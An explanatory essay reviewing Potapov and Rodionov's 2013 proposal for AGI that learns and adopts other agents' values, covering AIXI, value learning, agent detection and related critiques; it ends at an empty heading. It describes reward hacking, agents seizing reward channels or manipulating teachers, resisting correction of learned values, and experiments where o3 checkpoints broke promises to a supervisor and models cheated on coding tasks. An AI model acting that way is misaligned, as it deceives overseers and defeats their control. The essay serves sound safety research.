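# Potapov and Rodionov's Proposal for Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias in Artificial General Intelligence

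## What problem did Potapov and Rodionov set out to solve?

In 2013 Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, two researchers at AIDEUS in Russia, proposed a design for an artificial agent that learns what to value. The agent uses rewards only to get started. After that it looks for other agents around it, works out what they value, and acts on those values as its own. Potapov and Rodionov call this "universal empathy", but they don't claim that the agent feels anything.

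The design belongs to the early literature on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It came out of AGI-Impacts, a conference at Oxford on 10 and 11 December 2012. The philosopher Vincent Müller, one of the organisers, reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that they accepted 11 of 39 submissions. Potapov and Rodionov posted a preprint, *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, in August 2013, and Müller then included the paper in a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The issue had about 20,000 downloads in its first year, and the publisher suggested turning it into a book, according to Müller (2016). That book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also includes the paper. The formulas and numbers given here are from the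 preprint, and the journal version may differ in places.

### AIXI

Potapov and Rodionov started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. An agent is a system that exchanges signals with an environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it emits an action $y_k$ and receives an input $x_k$, which Hutter splits into an ordinary observation, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from its history. The value function gives the total future reward expected from a policy, and a reinforcement learning agent's only aim is to make that total large. Hutter explains that the arrangement is lopsided because people will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

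Hutter's agent doesn't know how its environment works, so it can't simply calculate the best action. To let it make predictions, Hutter uses Ray Solomonoff's theory of universal induction. The predictor considers every program that would have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This works well in principle. Solomonoff proved that if any computable process generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the total expected squared error over an infinite run is finite. The bound on that error grows with the length of the shortest program for the true process, so a simple environment can be learned with little total error.

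AIXI applies the same weighting to programs that could be the agent's environment, and then picks an action:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\ \max_{p\,:\,p(x_{<k})=y_{<k}y_k}\ \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{<k})=x_{<k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}_{k m_k}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $V^{pq}_{km_k}$ is the sum of the rewards that policy $p$ would collect from environment program $q$ between the present cycle $k$ and a horizon $m_k$, the last cycle the agent takes into account. $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of that program, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. The sum runs over every $q$ that, given the agent's past actions, would have returned exactly the inputs the agent received. The inner maximum is taken over the policies that agree with the agent's past actions and continue with action $y_k$. The arg max selects the action with the best score. All the learning happens in the condition under the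 sum. As Hutter puts it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns by eliminating programs once they no longer fit the history.

Take an agent with two buttons, A and B. It has pressed A three times and received a reward of 1 each time. Suppose that only two programs fit this history:

- One is 10 bits long. In it, A pays 1 for ever and B pays nothing.
- The other is 13 bits long. In it, A pays 1 three times and then dries up, after which B pays 5.

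The weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-13}$, so the shorter program counts eight times as much. Over the next cycle, in units of $2^{-13}$, button A scores $8 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 8$ and button B scores $8 \times 0 + 1 \times 5 = 5$, so the agent presses A. If the longer program had predicted 10 for button B, the agent would have pressed B, even though that program is less likely to be correct. If A returns 1 a fourth time, the longer program is permanently ruled out because it predicted 0.

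The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no computer can evaluate it exactly. AIXI is a definition of ideal behaviour, and Hutter presents it as one.

Potapov and Rodionov base their safety proposal on a universal agent that nobody can run because they think conclusions about it will probably still hold for real AGI, whatever form it takes. The proposal also continues their earlier research. *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2012) describes two camps in the field. Cognitive architectures, which assemble modules for functions such as perception, memory and planning, run on real machines but can't represent every kind of regularity. Models like AIXI can represent them all but are hopelessly slow. The 2012 paper recommends keeping the universal core and adding a "cognitive bias", meaning the prior knowledge and search shortcuts that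 make human thinking fast, provided that the additions shift the weights among world models without ruling any out. Potapov and Rodionov presented one such addition in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* at AGI-12, the sister conference of the Oxford meeting. The "ethical bias" of the 2013 title is another, a built-in form of world model with places for other agents and their values.

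The 2012 paper hints at why values would need special treatment. Given enough time, a universal agent with no bias could learn to adopt society's world models and search tricks. In a parenthesis, the authors doubt that it could adopt value functions the same way. AIXI can discover what people want, as a fact about its environment, and still go on maximising its own reward.

### What goes wrong with rewards

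The 2012 paper uses survival as its example of a goal that is hard to write down. A value function with one score for being alive and another for being dead is useless to a single learner, which has never been dead and can't predict death. Evolution can optimise such a function over many agents. Pain and pleasure give earlier warning, but they mislead whenever an agent must endure pain to stay alive, and an agent guided by them will pursue pleasure instead of the survival its designer wanted.

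Safety is a worse case of the same problem. Potapov and Rodionov argue that a safe reward function would have to refer to high-level things in the real world, such as people, and a newborn agent has no concepts for these. Its designers can't write a formula that refers to part of a world model that doesn't exist yet. A mature system may have the concepts, but there will always be ways to satisfy the stated goal that nobody wanted. Even curiosity, which looks harmless, gives an agent reason to acquire computing power and protect its reward channel, and Potapov and Rodionov think this could lead to human extinction.

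Potapov and Rodionov therefore conclude that rewards must come from outside, during the agent's life, from people or other adult agents who already know what is good. They call these "true" rewards. They are not much concerned with how the rewards are delivered. The teachers could have a dedicated channel, or the agent could have a built-in ability to recognise emotions or treat ordinary pain and pleasure as lessons during certain sensitive periods.

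Potapov and Rodionov worry that a capable agent could seize control of its own rewards. AIXI maximises $V$, the sum of the rewards it receives, and the formula doesn't include people's reasons for sending them. An agent that takes over the reward channel, or forces people to send rewards, therefore gets a high $V$ without doing any of the things the rewards were meant to encourage.

This depends on how far ahead the agent plans. As an invented example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, and that seizing the channel takes ten cycles without reward and then earns 1 per cycle. Over 100 cycles, honest work earns 60 and seizure earns 90. The two are equal at 25 cycles, so an agent that plans further ahead than that prefers seizure. Better teachers don't help, because they are part of the environment too, and an agent that can't seize the channel may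 still be able to force people to smile.

Hutter anticipated this in 2003, when he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might psychologically manipulate or threaten their human teachers. He called it a general problem that any successful AI would cause. He was less worried about direct tampering. He thought that where there are no people to manipulate and the rewards serve survival, AIXI might hack its own reward signal but would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering is unlikely to help it survive. That seems right only as long as tampering shortens the agent's life. An agent that could secure both the reward channel and its power supply would lose nothing by tampering, so I don't think the drug comparison removes the problem.

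Potapov and Rodionov conclude that "rewards should not be valuable themselves". The agent should instead value the state of the world that led a teacher to send the reward. To do this, it should generalise from the rewards it gets, look for the hidden factors behind them, and make those factors its values. This reverses the standard textbook view, stated by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, that the only purpose of estimating values is to achieve more reward. Potapov and Rodionov think reward should serve only to start the learning of values.

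*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* similarly sets aside reward learners in favour of a future AI whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs. It cites Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard for this idea, and Potapov and Rodionov respond to their two proposals.

### Dewey's and Hibbard's proposals

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argues that agents built to maximise expected reward will often work against people, because maximal reward is not a human goal. Dewey proposes instead a value learner, which considers many possible utility functions (rules that score possible histories of the world). It gives each function $U$ a probability based on the evidence, and scores a possible future $h$ by the weighted average $\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$. The designers don't have to know the right utility function, but they must tell the agent what counts as evidence about it.

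Potapov and Rodionov object that this is a general framework, with no technical details of how to achieve safety. The objection is fair, because the framework leaves most of the difficulty of human values to $P(U \mid h)$. For example, someone still has to specify how a smile that the agent has forced should count differently from a free one.

Hibbard's design has far more components. His AGI-12 paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, starts from the problem that learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it has already learned them. Hibbard avoids this circularity by dividing the work between two agents.

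The first-stage agent only learns. It observes people for a period that its designers set, then reports a model of the environment that includes a model of each person's values. The model is the single program $q$ that maximises $P(h \mid q)\,4^{-|q|}$, the probability that $q$ produces the observed history $h$ times a penalty for length. Unlike AIXI's sum, this is a finite calculation, because a program that lists the $n$-bit history scores $4^{-n}$ and any longer program scores less. The agent needs to see actions to learn how the world responds to them, so many separate, human-level surrogate agents act and talk to people. The history ends before the agent computes its report, so the report can't influence the data, and Hibbard proves that the agent will take no unintended action.

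The second-stage agent acts, and it scores a possible future by having its model of each person explore a simulation of that future and rate it between 0 and 1. It then averages the ratings in a way that gives extra weight to raising low ones. The models represent people as they were when the second stage began, so the agent gains nothing by altering people to make them easier to please. The list of people dates from the same moment, so the agent also gains nothing by creating new people who are easily satisfied. This directly addresses the problem of an agent that forces its teachers to send high values.

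Potapov and Rodionov reply that nobody can ever complete the first stage, because new people will be born with values that the model of the environment doesn't contain, so the model can never be final. As stated, this objection is weaker than they suppose, because Hibbard mentions "the birth of new humans" in the same paper. He says that the acting agent should relearn its model periodically, perhaps at every time step, and redefine its utility function as people change. Hibbard admits that this is risky, since the existing proofs that agents won't modify their utility functions don't cover a change that the designers have built in.

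Both sides expect the agent to keep learning values after it begins to act, but they disagree about whether it may act before it has learned them. Hibbard rules this out, so he needs the surrogates. Potapov and Rodionov would allow it because, they argue, an infant agent knows too little about the world to form a dangerous plan, and its values can grow along with its abilities.

AIXI as Hutter defined it can't develop values in this way. Each environment program $q$ is an undivided model of the whole history, and no part of it has to represent a situation in the world, so the program contains nothing the agent could attach a value to.

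## How would the agent turn rewards into values of its own?

An agent can value a kind of situation only if it can recognise that situation when it recurs. A single input $x_t$ usually leaves out too much for this. For example, a photo of a ball in mid-air doesn't show which way the ball is going. The same photo can come before different events, so to an agent that treated it as the full state of the world, the rules would seem to keep changing. Two photos in a row show the ball's direction. For the general case, Potapov and Rodionov rely on a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. Roughly, if a finite number of quantities determine the state of the environment, a finite run of past inputs is enough to reconstruct that state.

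With 100 possible inputs, there are $10^{20}$ runs of length ten, so the agent would almost never meet the same run twice. It has to learn which runs belong together. Potapov and Rodionov use universal induction for this, but they don't require each program to account for the whole history at once, as AIXI does.

### Representations

Their method is the representational minimum description length principle, which came from work on computer vision. Potapov and colleagues note that searching directly for the program behind one large image would involve far more than $10^{100000}$ alternatives, so a practical system has to divide its data into pieces and describe each one separately.

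Done naively, this wastes bits. Write $K(f)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data $f$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. When pieces have a lot in common, $K(f_1 \dots f_n)$ is much smaller than $K(f_1) + \dots + K(f_n)$, because separate programs have to repeat the shared part. The remedy is to put the shared part into one program $S$, the representation. Each piece then needs only a short description $q_i$ such that $U(Sq_i) = f_i$, where $U$ is a universal computer. The best representation is the $S$ that minimises

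$$\ell(S) + \sum_i \ell(q_i)$$

Suppose each of 1,000 images takes 10,000 bits to describe on its own, and 8,000 of those bits describe things all the images share, such as how edges and shading work. Separate programs need 10 million bits in total. A shared representation $S$ of 8,000 bits plus a 2,000-bit description of each image needs 2,008,000. The first term in the formula penalises an $S$ that contains all the images, and the second penalises an $S$ with nothing useful in it.

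For the agent, the pieces are stretches of its input history. A description $q_i$ that regenerates a stretch, given the agent's actions, is a candidate for a generalized state. Potapov and Rodionov put these descriptions into AIXI's formula in place of the undivided program $q$. To get the value of taking action $y$ in state $s$, they keep only the sets of descriptions whose latest member is $s$:

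$$Q(s,y) = \max_{p} \sum_{\{q_i\}\,:\,q_k = s} 2^{-\ell(\{q_i\})}\, V^{p\{q_i\}}_{k m_k}$$

Here $p$ ranges over policies that fit the agent's past actions and take $y$ next. The descriptions must reproduce the inputs so far, and $V$ is still the total predicted reward. Once the agent has learned these values, it can work out which state it is in, or would be in, and use $Q$ to choose its actions without aiming at rewards directly.

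A representation has to rebuild each stretch exactly, so two stretches that differ in any detail need different descriptions, unless the agent's own actions account for the difference. An exact description therefore can't stand for a *kind* of situation. To value a kind of situation, the agent would have to split the description into a part for the kind (someone is asleep in the room) and a part for the details (the light, the colour of the blanket), and attach the value only to the first. Potapov and Rodionov don't explain where it would split the description. Description length is a poor guide to what matters to people, since the difference between a sleeping person and a dead one may take very few bits of an image.

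The formula for $Q$ also needs a small correction. Its weights reflect how well $s$ explains the history, so an improbable state gets a score near zero however good or bad it is. This doesn't affect comparisons between two actions in the same state, but to compare states, the agent should divide $Q$ by the total weight of the descriptions that end in $s$.

### Higher levels

A representation that suits the agent's early data will suit its later data less well. If the agent revises $S$, the old generalized states change their meaning, and the values attached to them no longer refer to the same things. If it keeps $S$, its model of the world stays childish. Potapov and Rodionov's solution is to leave the old representation alone and build another on top of it. The descriptions at one level become the data for the next:

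$$U\big(S^{(l)}\{q^{(l)}_i\}\,y_{<k}\big) = q^{(l-1)}_1 \dots q^{(l-1)}_n$$

Each description at level $l$ usually covers several at the level below. The agent predicts and plans mostly at its highest level. Values at the lower levels stay fixed, and the agent can look them up without predicting anything.

At first the agent has only short runs of input, and it maximises reward. The values it learns at this stage then serve as the teaching signal for the next level. For example, if it has learned to give angry voices a low value, its teachers no longer need to send a reward signal when it breaks someone's cup. They can get angry, which puts the agent in a state it already avoids. After enough cases like this, it may learn to give a low value to damaging other people's things.

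Potapov and Rodionov compare this to raising children, whom adults teach by appealing to values the children already have. They admit that nobody can prove theoretically that the approach is safe. They still prefer it to a permanent supply of true rewards, which a capable agent might seize, and to attaching values by hand to a finished model of the world.

Potapov and colleagues conclude that an AGI must either have strong built-in biases or learn better value functions during its life. Children do both, so their example doesn't show that learning would be enough for an agent without those biases. Potapov and colleagues themselves treat emotions as inborn aids to survival and describe natural intelligence as "one large survival heuristic".

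### The stored-value experiment

Potapov and Rodionov tested one part of this scheme, the freezing of learned values, in a small simulated world with 51 states arranged in levels. The agent starts in the single state at level 0, where five actions lead to the five states of level 1. It moves down one level at a time to level 10, where the only action returns it to the start, so a lap takes 11 actions. Every outcome has a random somatic reward between 0 and 1. The return action from one of the five states at level 10 also has a social reward of -100, which the agent cannot predict from the somatic rewards.

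They built three versions of the world. In the first, each state on levels 1 to 9 offers four actions, and each action always leads to the same state on the next level. In the second, each state offers two actions, and each action has two possible outcomes with random probabilities. The third is like the second, except that the two outcomes are neighbouring states and are equally likely.

The agent learns by SARSA, a standard rule in which it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for its next action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random.

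In the first stage the agent receives both kinds of reward. Potapov and Rodionov then store its estimates as $Q'$, switch off the social reward and redraw all the somatic rewards. Without the redrawing, the agent could do well by repeating its old route. From then on the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + (1-\gamma)\gamma_m Q'(s,a) + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ scales a stored long-run total down to the size of a single reward, and $\gamma_m$ sets the weight of the stored values relative to the new somatic rewards. Potapov and Rodionov don't report the settings they used, so the numbers in this example are assumed. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma_m = 1$, and let the stored value of the bad action be -90. The stored term is then $0.1 \times (-90) = -9$. The somatic reward is at most 1, so the total reward for the action is at most -8. If the current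 estimates are 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, one update lowers the estimate for the bad action to -0.8 or less. Without the stored term, the update could raise it to as much as 0.1.

The table gives the reported percentage of bad states for each agent in the second stage. The figures in brackets are mean rewards per action, which include the -100 even when the agent did not receive it. All the figures are averages over many randomly generated worlds.

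| World | Social reward kept on | Social reward off | Social reward off, stored values added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcomes | 2.1% (0.48) | 30.2% (0.0) | 2.1% (0.43) |
| Random outcomes | 9.2% (0.073) | 78.4% (-1.14) | 8.9% (0.076) |
| Neighbouring states | 3.1% (0.16) | 60.0% (-0.85) | 2.1% (0.17) |

The agent with stored values did about as well as the one that kept receiving social reward, and far better than the one that lost it. Potapov and Rodionov say this was to be expected.

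The comparison between columns is safer to use than the absolute figures, because the two measures are inconsistent with each other. If 78.4% of laps ended with the bad action, the penalty alone would average about -7.1 per action. Somatic rewards of around 0.5 would bring the mean to about -6.6, but the reported mean is -1.14. That mean fits a bad ending on about 18% of laps, which is close to the one in five expected if the agent ignores the social reward and so has no reason to prefer any of the five final states. The 78.4% can't be a share of all actions either, because at most one action in 11 can be the bad one.

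The agent also learned $Q'$ from both kinds of reward, so $Q'$ still includes somatic rewards that no longer exist. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these old rewards can account for up to 10 of a stored value and so contribute up to 1 per step, as much as the largest new somatic reward. Much of this contribution is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice, but the rest draws the agent towards places that used to be pleasant.

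In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn about reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Storing $Q'$ as a reward creates this mixture, because $Q'$ rates an action by what it used to lead to. An agent that once went down a corridor to get food would still be rewarded for going down it after the food had moved.

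### Does the agent pursue states or reward?

The simulated world has no reward channel to seize, so the experiment can't settle whether an agent with learned values would want to seize one. Potapov and Rodionov think it would aim at valuable states of the world instead. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give a reason to doubt this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate a message about that goal from what the message describes. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute that.

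In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen: the reward depends on the number on the box, or on the number that reaches the camera. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then gets a reward of 1, it has good reason to take control of the camera and keep people away from it. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on a few assumptions, including that the agent isn't strongly biased in advance towards the explanation that people intended.

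Potapov and Rodionov's agent faces the same ambiguity when it looks for the hidden factor behind a reward. "The room was tidy" and "the teacher pressed the button" may both explain the reward in every lesson. Once the lessons end, the agent has nothing more to test, but it also keeps whichever explanation it favoured at the time. The problem then returns at each new level, because a valued lower-level state takes the place of the button. For example, an agent that learns about kindness from smiles can get smiles without being kind.

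The interviewer presents Cohen with an opposing argument from "Reward is not the optimization target", a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, and that the trained agent needn't care about reward or even have a concept of it. The interviewer compares this to breeding from the best dog in a litter of ten, when none of the dogs ever learns there was a contest. If Turner is right, ordinary training already gives agents goals other than reward, though which goals is an open question. His argument describes the SARSA agent, which has a table of numbers and no representation of where rewards come from, but it doesn't help with AIXI, whose formula ranks actions by predicted reward.

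Cohen replies that an agent that keeps facing new tasks has to treat some observation as evidence of what it should do. In an unfamiliar video game, for example, it has to watch the score, which it can then interfere with. Cohen also doubts that an agent could be far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

Evolution selected people for reproduction, but most people don't aim at that, which looks like a counterexample to Cohen's argument. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live, while a learning algorithm can also try out policies on imagined situations. Which argument applies more, Cohen's or Turner's, depends on whether the agent still has to find out what its goal is after training. Potapov and Rodionov's agent does, because it keeps building new levels, so Cohen's applies more.

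Experiments on language models now show that training on reward can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader, the program that scores its answers, will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

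They did this with checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training on reward had made the model more responsive to the grader. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It also doesn't show whether the grader's approval is the model's final goal or a means to another.

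Other cheating seems to have a different cause. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories with no cheating in them to find an internal signal in three models that tracks how badly a task is going. On very hard or impossible coding tasks, the signal rose in the turns before a model cheated. Moderately reducing the signal in one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, led to less cheating. A model can therefore cheat because it is failing, even if it doesn't seek reward in general.

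A commenter on Turner's later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, takes a middle view that fits both results. The commenter suggests that o3 wants to "solve the task", where solving it is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant, but that o3 probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward signal if it could.

Potapov and Rodionov were right that a trained agent need not pursue the reward signal itself, but they had less reason to expect it to pursue the state of the world its teachers had in mind. It could learn to pursue many other things, such as a grader's approval or a passing test, and storing the learned values would preserve these goals just as well.

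### Can values and abilities grow together?

Potapov and Rodionov are right that an infant agent knows too little to plan anything dangerous, since a plan to deceive its teachers requires a model of the world that includes them. But an agent can do harm without planning to. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites an estimate that a standard deep reinforcement learning agent makes about a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. The infant agent is safe only if its teachers also limit what it can physically do.

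The design doesn't ensure that the agent's values develop as fast as its abilities. The agent needs data and computing power to form a new level of representation, but it needs teachers and time to learn values at that level. An agent with a large library could form detailed models of people and institutions in a few days, before anyone had taught it what to value about them. It would then plan at the new level using only its old values, and Potapov and Rodionov concede that low-level values don't discriminate well. The agent could therefore understand people well enough to force them to smile and still value only the smile. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that good goals don't appear automatically as a system gets smarter.

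Language models learn about people, companies and graders from text before anyone trains them with rewards, so they have no infant stage in which rewards come first. This reverses the order that Potapov and Rodionov had in mind. A designer could restore the order by preventing the agent from planning at a new level until its values at that level had passed some test, but the proposal includes no such check.

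A value can also be wrong when the agent stores it. Higher levels learn from lower ones, so an early mistake would spread upwards, and a mature agent might resist having it corrected. Everitt and colleagues describe an argument that agents should not want to change their utility functions, because a future self with different goals would serve the present goals less well. The argument holds if the agent judges possible futures by its current values, can foresee how a change would affect its behaviour, and has values that don't themselves favour the change. The SARSA agent fails the first condition because it has no model of the future, but a full version of Potapov and Rodionov's agent could meet all three.

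Even the SARSA agent would have trouble correcting a mistake. Suppose the teachers were wrong and the bad action was harmless. With the settings assumed earlier, the stored value still subtracts 9 from the reward each time the agent tries the action, and no somatic reward exceeds 1, so the agent will keep avoiding it. Lowering $\gamma_m$ to 0.1 cuts the penalty to 0.9, which a high enough somatic reward can outweigh, but such a reward can then also outweigh the penalty when the teachers were right.

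## How would the agent find other agents and adopt their values?

So far the agent has depended on people to teach it, first with rewards and later by putting it in states it already likes or dislikes. Potapov and Rodionov think that permanently controlling an agent's values this way may be a problem. They would prefer the agent to identify people's values by itself. To do so, it needs a model of the world that represents people as agents with values.

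### The multi-agent world model

In place of AIXI's undivided environment program $q$, Potapov and Rodionov use a model with separate parts:

$$\tilde q = q_{env},\ \big\{\tilde p^{(i)},\ xy^{(i)}_{<k}\big\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here $q_{env}$ is whatever the agent can't describe compactly as another agent. It takes in every agent's actions and returns every agent's inputs. Each $\tilde p^{(i)}$ is the program of one other agent, and $xy^{(i)}_{<k}$ is that agent's supposed history of observations, rewards and actions. The modelling agent can't see these histories, so it has to guess them. If $N = 0$, there are no other agents and the model is the same as AIXI's, so the new form doesn't rule out any world.

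When a world contains other agents, this form makes good models of it shorter, because the general idea of an agent is already built in. Shorter models get more weight, so the agent comes to believe in other agents sooner. This is the "ethical bias" of the title. Despite the name, it affects only what the agent readily believes, and an agent can understand people's values very well without sharing them, as con artists do.

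Adopting those values is a separate step that changes the agent's goals, and plain AIXI never takes it. Potapov and Rodionov don't write out a new formula for choosing actions, but their experiments suggest one in which $V$ adds the other agent's rewards to the agent's own.

To keep the theory simple, Potapov and Rodionov at first assume that other agents have AIXI's form. AIXI values only its reward signal, so an agent that adopted such values literally would have reason to seize the other agent's reward channel on that agent's behalf. If the other agent were a person, this might mean giving them drugs. To avoid this, the agent would have to work out which states of the world the person cares about.

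### The detection test

Potapov and Rodionov tested whether an agent's own history contains enough evidence to infer that another agent exists. In their simulated world, the next state $s'$ depends on the current state $s$, the observing agent's action $a_1$ and the other agent's simultaneous action $a_2$. Both agents learn by SARSA and occasionally act at random. The test compares the number of bits needed to describe the observing agent's history under two models.

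The one-agent model treats the other agent as noise. It needs a table of the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_1)$, plus an average of $H(s' \mid s, a_1)$ bits per cycle to record the outcome. $H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome with a code that fits its probabilities.

The two-agent model needs a larger table, $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, plus the other agent's rewards, its initial estimates and the SARSA rule, which takes a few tens of bytes. But the model can replay the other agent's learning and predict which action that agent will prefer in each cycle, so it needs extra bits only for the random actions and any randomness in the world.

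In both deterministic and random worlds, the two-agent description started out longer and became much shorter after enough cycles. Potapov and Rodionov conclude that an agent can detect another agent from its own data. However, they supplied the correct two-agent model and didn't consider how an agent would find it or how well a wrong guess about the other agent's values would do.

Suppose the other agent has four actions and randomly departs from its preferred one 10% of the time. Recording which cycles are departures takes $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.469$ bits per cycle. Recording which of the three remaining actions it took adds $0.1 \log_2 3 = 0.158$, for a total of 0.627. The paper gives the number of bits needed to record the departures as $-k\log_2\varepsilon$ for $k$ cycles, which is 3.32 bits per cycle when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That is far too high, since listing every action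 would take only 2 bits per cycle.

The two-agent model does better when the other agent's preferences change. Suppose that each of the four actions leads to a different state, and that the other agent prefers action A for the first half of the record, then learns better and prefers B. A single table has to average over both halves, across which A and B each turn up about 47% of the time, so it needs 1.35 bits per cycle. The two-agent model predicts the switch and still needs 0.627, about 0.73 fewer.

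If each agent has five states and four actions, the multi-agent model's tables have 720 more entries than the one-agent model's. At 10 bits an entry, plus 400 bits for SARSA, the multi-agent model is 7,600 bits longer, and it needs a record of about 10,500 cycles to make up the difference.

Once the other agent stops learning, the saving disappears. If its policy is fixed, then

$$H(s' \mid s, a_1)\ \le\ H(a_2 \mid s) + H(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

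The left side is the number of bits the one-agent model needs per cycle. The right side is the number the two-agent model needs to encode the other agent's action and then the result. Encoding both can't take fewer bits than encoding the result alone. In the example, both models now need 0.627 bits. If the three less preferred actions all led to the same state, the one-agent model would need only 0.469 bits, because it wouldn't have to specify which of them the other agent took. A two-agent code that averaged over the possible actions instead of naming one would only match the one-agent model.

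The test therefore detects another agent only if the record includes some of its learning. If the record begins after the other agent's behavior has settled, the two-agent model never gains enough to offset its larger tables. Potapov and Rodionov partly concede this when they say that a world with a converged SARSA agent looks like one with no other agent. But they want their agent to learn from "mature" agents whose values are already good, and mature agents are more likely to have settled habits.

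### What counts as an agent?

A settled agent can still stand out when its goal is much shorter to state than its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot of what the network does.

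They turned this idea into a test. An observer starts by treating a system as equally likely to be an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, or a device, which simply maps inputs to outputs. The observer then updates these odds based on how well each kind of model predicts the system's behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. In the agent models, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models predicted its path about 940 times better than the device models. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the test classed it as a device. For a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, the test gave a 92% probability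 that it was a device.

One triangle turned from one balloon to another, as if its goal had changed. It looked like an agent only when the agent models allowed goals to change.

The method doesn't require these triangles to be learning, so it avoids the weakness of the SARSA test. But the observer already had the map, a list of the four possible goals and a clearly marked object to watch, all of which Potapov and Rodionov's agent would have to discover.

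Orseau and colleagues also point out that a universal learner with no built-in idea of an agent can still represent one by including a general-purpose interpreter for agents in its world model. This lengthens the model by at most the length of the interpreter, however many agents there are and however long the learner watches them. The ethical bias therefore saves at most this fixed number of bits. That could matter a great deal early on, but with enough evidence an unbiased learner would make nearly the same predictions.

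Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to judging agency from observed behaviour alone. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly without trying to. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Finding out whether a system would do so requires an intervention. A mouse will change direction if someone moves the cheese from the right of its cage to the left and it has a chance to learn this, whereas the rock will stay as it is if someone widens the pipe.

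This test would identify a settled SARSA agent if its learning was still switched on. If its learning was off, Kenton and colleagues would say the agent was the training process that produced it. Similarly, a thermostat is an agent only when taken together with its designers.

Their algorithm for finding agents also has trouble when a person and a robot share the same goal, which is the situation Potapov and Rodionov hope to create. It assigns all of the person's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. Its results also depend on which variables the investigator includes.

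*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively because any measure of it reflects only how well a model fits a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also goes further, arguing that it is circular to infer agency from outward behaviour and recommending that we look at the underlying mechanisms.

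Whether a system is "really" an agent may matter little to someone who only wants to predict it, but it matters much more for a machine that adopts the values of every agent it finds. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit. If the firm is an agent, a universally empathic machine would adopt its interest in profit along with its customers' interest in low prices. Potapov and Rodionov ask how to combine the values of different agents but leave the question open. They also wonder whether the universe could be compactly described as an agent. Their machine would then adopt the universe's goals, and they ask whether that would be safe.

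### Universal agents that model each other

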